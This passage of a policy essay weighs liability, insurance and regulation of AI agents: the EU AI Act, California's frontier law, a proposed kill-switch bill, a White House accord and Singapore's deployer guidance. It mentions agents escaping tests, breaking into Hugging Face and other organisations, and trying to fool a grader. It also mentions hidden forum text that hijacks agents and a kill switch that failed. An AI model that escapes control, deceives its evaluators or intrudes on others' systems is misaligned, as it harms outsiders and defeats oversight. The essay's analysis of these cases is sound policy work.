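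Compulsory insurance deals with this better than a stricter standard does. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would have to charge at least $500,000 a year, and could charge $250,000 less if the start-up took the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the start-up has taken it.

A rich company may also expect not to pay, because nobody will trace the harm to it. If victims can trace one loss in five, the same precaution saves the company only $50,000 a year, so again it isn't worth buying. In theory, a court could correct for this by awarding five times the damage in the cases victims do trace. That would be $250 million here, which many companies couldn't pay either.

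Tracing harm to its source is a real problem, though the one-in-five figure is invented. *The Agents are Escaping* notes that it took ten days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI, even though OpenAI is a large company and came forward by itself. The paper expects tracing to be harder when an agent doesn't come from a major developer. Lowenstein Sandler adds that the companies that caused the incidents held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else prompted them to.

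Harsh liability could make harm harder to discover, because a company that expects to pay for everything it finds has a reason not to search or keep records. When Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, for example, it gave them evidence they could use to sue Anthropic. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their decisions about safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness, but this doesn't give companies a reason to look for victims. Lower damages for harm that a company reports promptly, and much higher damages for harm that it conceals, would give it a reason to look.

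## The case for public authorities

Someone who sues over harm done by an agent has to find out that an agent was involved and whose it was. A regulator can require precautions before any harm occurs, which protects people without their having to know either fact. Supporters of regulation argue that companies spend too little on protecting outsiders, because outsiders bear the losses, and that competition makes this worse by putting any company that slows down to be careful at a disadvantage. They conclude that governments have to act, because only governments can force companies to disclose embarrassing facts, set minimum standards for a whole industry and pursue offenders across borders.

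A public authority does most of its preventive work by telling developers, deployers, banks or shops what they must do. No official would check the dishwasher owner's order for a pump, for example. The case for regulation therefore depends on whether those companies would do enough without being required to.

### Incentives and competition

A developer bears only part of the damage when its agents break into other people's computers, so it has too little reason to prevent these break-ins. But companies' behaviour in 2026 doesn't completely fit this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work after their agents escaped from tests, and South Korean banks spent more on security after customers withdrew deposits.

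The public knew about those incidents or would soon have learned of them. When OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages, the company disclosed nothing until outsiders had worked out what happened. Companies seem to have a fair incentive to protect outsiders from harm that will become public, but a much weaker incentive when the harm will probably stay hidden.

The claim about competition is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose two developers could each delay a release by a month to fix a security flaw. The fix saves a company $20 million in expected losses. The delay costs it $10 million in sales if its rival also waits, but $60 million if the rival releases on time. A company that releases on time while its rival waits gains $50 million in sales. Each company's result would be:

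| | Rival delays | Rival releases on time |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +$10 million | −$40 million |
| Company releases on time | +$50 million | $0 |

Each company is better off releasing on time, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and gain nothing, although each would have been $10 million better off if both had waited. A rule that made both wait would benefit the companies as well as outsiders.

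They can't easily make such a rule themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

Amodei (2026) also thinks competition can make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but some other evidence suggests that careful companies can survive. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic disclosed a training delay of its own in November, according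 to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI's pause lasted less than two weeks, though, and a precaution that took six months would be a much harder test.

### What only governments can do

Governments are hardest to replace in requiring disclosure. A business can demand information from its AI supplier in a contract, but people whose records an agent steals usually have no contract with anyone involved. A legislature can require developers to report all serious incidents, including those victims never notice, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into.

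Private companies can sometimes enforce minimum standards without a government, but none has the power to do so over every AI developer. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks have that power over shops because shops need them. The networks have a common security standard for shops that handle card numbers, and a shop that ignores it can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

The claim about borders is the weakest of the three. Police can arrest a hacker and courts can extradite him, which no company can do, but first someone has to identify him. Nobody has identified the attackers in most of the suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial firms since 2024. When the Conficker worm spread around the world, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names did much of the work of containing it.

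A government with all these powers would still have to decide whom to regulate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators normally assume a firm knows the risks of its business and can control them. But a bank that uses an agent may not know about flaws that the model's developer has already found. Other risks appear only when one company's software interacts with another's, so nobody knows about them in advance. The paper proposes keeping the bank primarily responsible but extending regulation to its suppliers, based on how much each contributes to the risk, what it knows about the risk and what it can do to prevent it. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would give companies like Microsoft more duties.

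### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the most ambitious binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act works for agents, which hardly existed when the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. An agent normally combines a general-purpose model with other software, so two sets of rules can apply to it.

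The first set covers models and has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce any "systemic risks" they find. They must also protect the models from theft. A code of practice spells out how. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that does so benefits from a presumption that it complies with the law. Everyone who follows it must assess four risks:

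- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code suits agents fairly well. Developers have to test a model with tools attached, as it would work inside an agent, and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. They also have to bring in outside evaluators and allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. The attack on Hugging Face involved two of the four risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. But the Act's duties centre on models that companies put on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they apply to an unreleased research model like one of the two involved in the attack.

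The second set covers complete AI systems, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or is meant for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

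Shopping isn't a sensitive area, so most of these duties wouldn't apply to an agent sold only for shopping. But under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system, such as a general assistant, counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. If Meta advertised Muse as a way to sort job applicants, Muse would count as high-risk even if its terms of service forbade that use.

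When the postponed duties apply, the companies that build high-risk agents will have to manage risks throughout a product's life and make it accurate, robust and secure. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy means much for an agent. They describe an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Claude handled parts of the job competently, but nobody could have predicted its failures from a test with right and wrong answers.

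They find a similar problem with the security duty. The Act requires builders to protect a system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, and it lists examples such as inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text on a repair forum arguably belongs on that list. But the examples all involve tampering at a particular point, and an attacker might instead lead an agent to a bad result through a series of steps that each look harmless.

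The more serious gap concerns organisations that deploy agents they did not build. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the agent and keep logs, but the Act requires little else of them to ensure that the agent works properly. Yet they often choose its tools, permissions and working environment, the controls that can limit damage when a model fails. Gardhouse and colleagues rightly call this light treatment "concerning". A bank could follow its supplier's instructions exactly and still give an agent access to far more customer records than its task requires.

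The July amendment helps in one situation, when a business turns a general assistant into a high-risk system, for example by using it to grade exams. That business takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, explain the system's known failures and allow testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way. This is close to making whoever changes a default responsible for the result. In other cases, model developers owe their customers a "good understanding" of a model's limits, but the Act gives customers little power to demand more than general warnings.

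Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which supervise many AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that an agent can end up supervised by neither, and that occasional checks are a poor way to supervise software that acts continuously.

### California's law and federal standards

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can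 seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its provision on losing control of a model requires a report only if someone dies or is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack wouldn't count. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another provision, about models that deceive their developers, because the agents were trying to fool a grader. But that provision also requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report whenever a model breaks into an outsider's system, whatever the damage.

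At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards for agents, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agent security and identity. Early that year, NIST also asked for public comments on how to secure agents and how organisations should identify and authorise them. Any standards or guidance that NIST produces from this work are voluntary.

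Voluntary standards can gain legal weight. Negligence law is uncertain partly because there is little agreement on what a careful AI company does. Once NIST describes good practice, a victim can point to a deployer's failure to follow it, and businesses and government agencies can write the standard into their contracts. Standards will take time to gain this weight, and they do little to influence companies that expect never to be sued.

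### A kill switch

Congress is considering a much stronger power in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

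On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". A developer without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

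The bill is not yet law. In late November, Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

CISA's rules would matter a great deal because the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" can be read broadly. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That could describe a hijacked agent that forwards someone's inbox, and few people would want to shut down a model with millions of users for that.

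The bill would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The government could not have ordered a shutdown before anyone knew whose model it was. A switch would be more useful against a swarm that keeps running after investigators have found its developer. One of OpenAI's switches failed during the escape in September, which is a good argument for making companies test them.

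### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

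1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

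This design is sensible and addresses some of what went wrong in the summer. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alert in June. Under the accord, somebody outside their team would have had to ask whether such alerts led to action.

But the accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

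It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. It is too early to say whether the companies will meet these deadlines.

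The FTC's involvement could give the promises some force, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public commitments, but it is unclear whether it would do so here. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and TRUSTe's unreliable privacy certificates are a discouraging precedent. The accord also covers only frontier models, so it leaves out the many businesses that build agents from them.

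### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The authority asks them to assess and limit the risks before an agent starts work, make specific people accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and help users use it responsibly.

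For a shop that uses an agent to issue refunds, this might mean giving the agent access to orders but not payroll, capping each refund, requiring a person to approve large ones, and making a named manager responsible for the agent's mistakes. The framework also recognises approval fatigue.

Like NIST's standards, the framework is voluntary, although an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. It addresses the areas that the EU Act covers least, and it applies whether or not an agent counts as high-risk. It will mostly help organisations that already want to be careful. A regulator could make parts of it compulsory where outsiders have most to lose, for example at banks and hospitals.

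### What AI companies have asked for

In August 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the largest developers, jointly called on governments to do more about AI cyberattacks. One would expect this from the example of the two developers, since each can take precautions more easily when its rivals have to take them too.

Amodei's September essay goes further and asks for slower progress. He doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The plan has three parts:

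1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

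Anthropic committed to the first part immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They should be harder to mislead than an auditor who visits once a year, and they could have seen OpenAI's June alert when it happened. In November he also outlined legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a slower pace, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the development of its own successors.

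He thinks researchers would use the time well because they can study how dangerous behaviour arises in current models. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a delay would achieve. Slowing down would help most with overreach by very capable models. It would do much less to prevent hijacked purchases, because the agents people already use are vulnerable. It might even leave some of those agents vulnerable for longer if better models resist hidden instructions more reliably.

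Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a leading company benefits from rules that preserve its position. His plan could still be right, but his interest in it is a good reason to let people outside the industry decide the limits.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the federal law the company wants. Developers would publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, as California and New York already require. They would also report regularly on their overall risks and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The federal law would replace state laws on those subjects only, so states could still regulate matters such as consumer protection.

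### Speed, expertise and capture

People who doubt that governments can do this job often point first to how slowly they work. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Lawfare adds that many American bills treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not fit the models that exist when the bills become law.

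Legislators can avoid some of this by putting the goal in the law and the details in something easier to revise, as the EU did with its code of practice. Governments can also act very quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls.

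Fast action has its own drawback, because nobody outside the government could tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the details confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy organisations asked the president in September to publish them. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. While the rules are secret, companies can't prepare for them and the public can't judge whether officials apply them fairly.

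Officials may also know too little to supervise agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervision takes deep technical knowledge and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more expertise than most, let agents act on real people during its July tests. But it noticed within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic, with far more money, took longer to discover what their agents had done. Governments don't need to match the companies' knowledge if they can make the companies share it, which is another reason to prioritize disclosure and embedded evaluators.

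Large companies may also shape the rules in their favour. They may support requirements that only they can afford, though a revenue threshold like California's largely deals with this by exempting start-ups from the heaviest duties. They may also try to weaken the rules that apply to themselves, which a threshold doesn't prevent. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's part in writing Europe's standards and codes could dilute them. Regulators can't write good standards without people who understand the technology, most of whom work for the companies, but they can publish the drafts, record who asked for each change and pay independent experts to respond.

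### Models beyond the law's reach

No American or European rule for developers will stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model made elsewhere. Strict rules might even push more users towards such models.

Rules on developers are a poor defence against misuse of open-weight models, but governments can also regulate targets and deployers. Fixing the deficiencies that inspectors found at South Korean financial firms, for example, makes a break-in harder whichever model the attacker uses. Governments can also require deployers that use foreign models to isolate their agents and limit what the agents are permitted to do.

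International agreement would help more, and it is the least developed part of Amodei's plan. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that a few rich democracies design and present to them. That seems right for limits on how fast countries may develop AI, because a government could lose a lot by agreeing to them. A narrower agreement might be easier. According to Amodei, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both countries would gain from early warning about runaway agents, even if they agreed on nothing else.

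### An administration against "robust regulation"

In the United States, the most immediate obstacle is political. On November 19, 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The administration's legislative framework proposes no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the framework. If it did, California's reporting requirements might end before any federal ones replaced them.

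The administration fears that regulation would slow American companies and let China catch up. This concern is fair for limits on how fast companies can train new models, but much less convincing for a duty to report break-ins or test a kill switch, because both cost little compared with training a frontier model. Some security rules could help American companies compete, since a bank is more likely to buy an agent if it can find out how the agent has failed.

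The administration hasn't really left companies alone, either. It took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June without publishing a standard, and it now sets dates for the promises in its accord. A company that has to plan for sudden orders might be better off with a written law.
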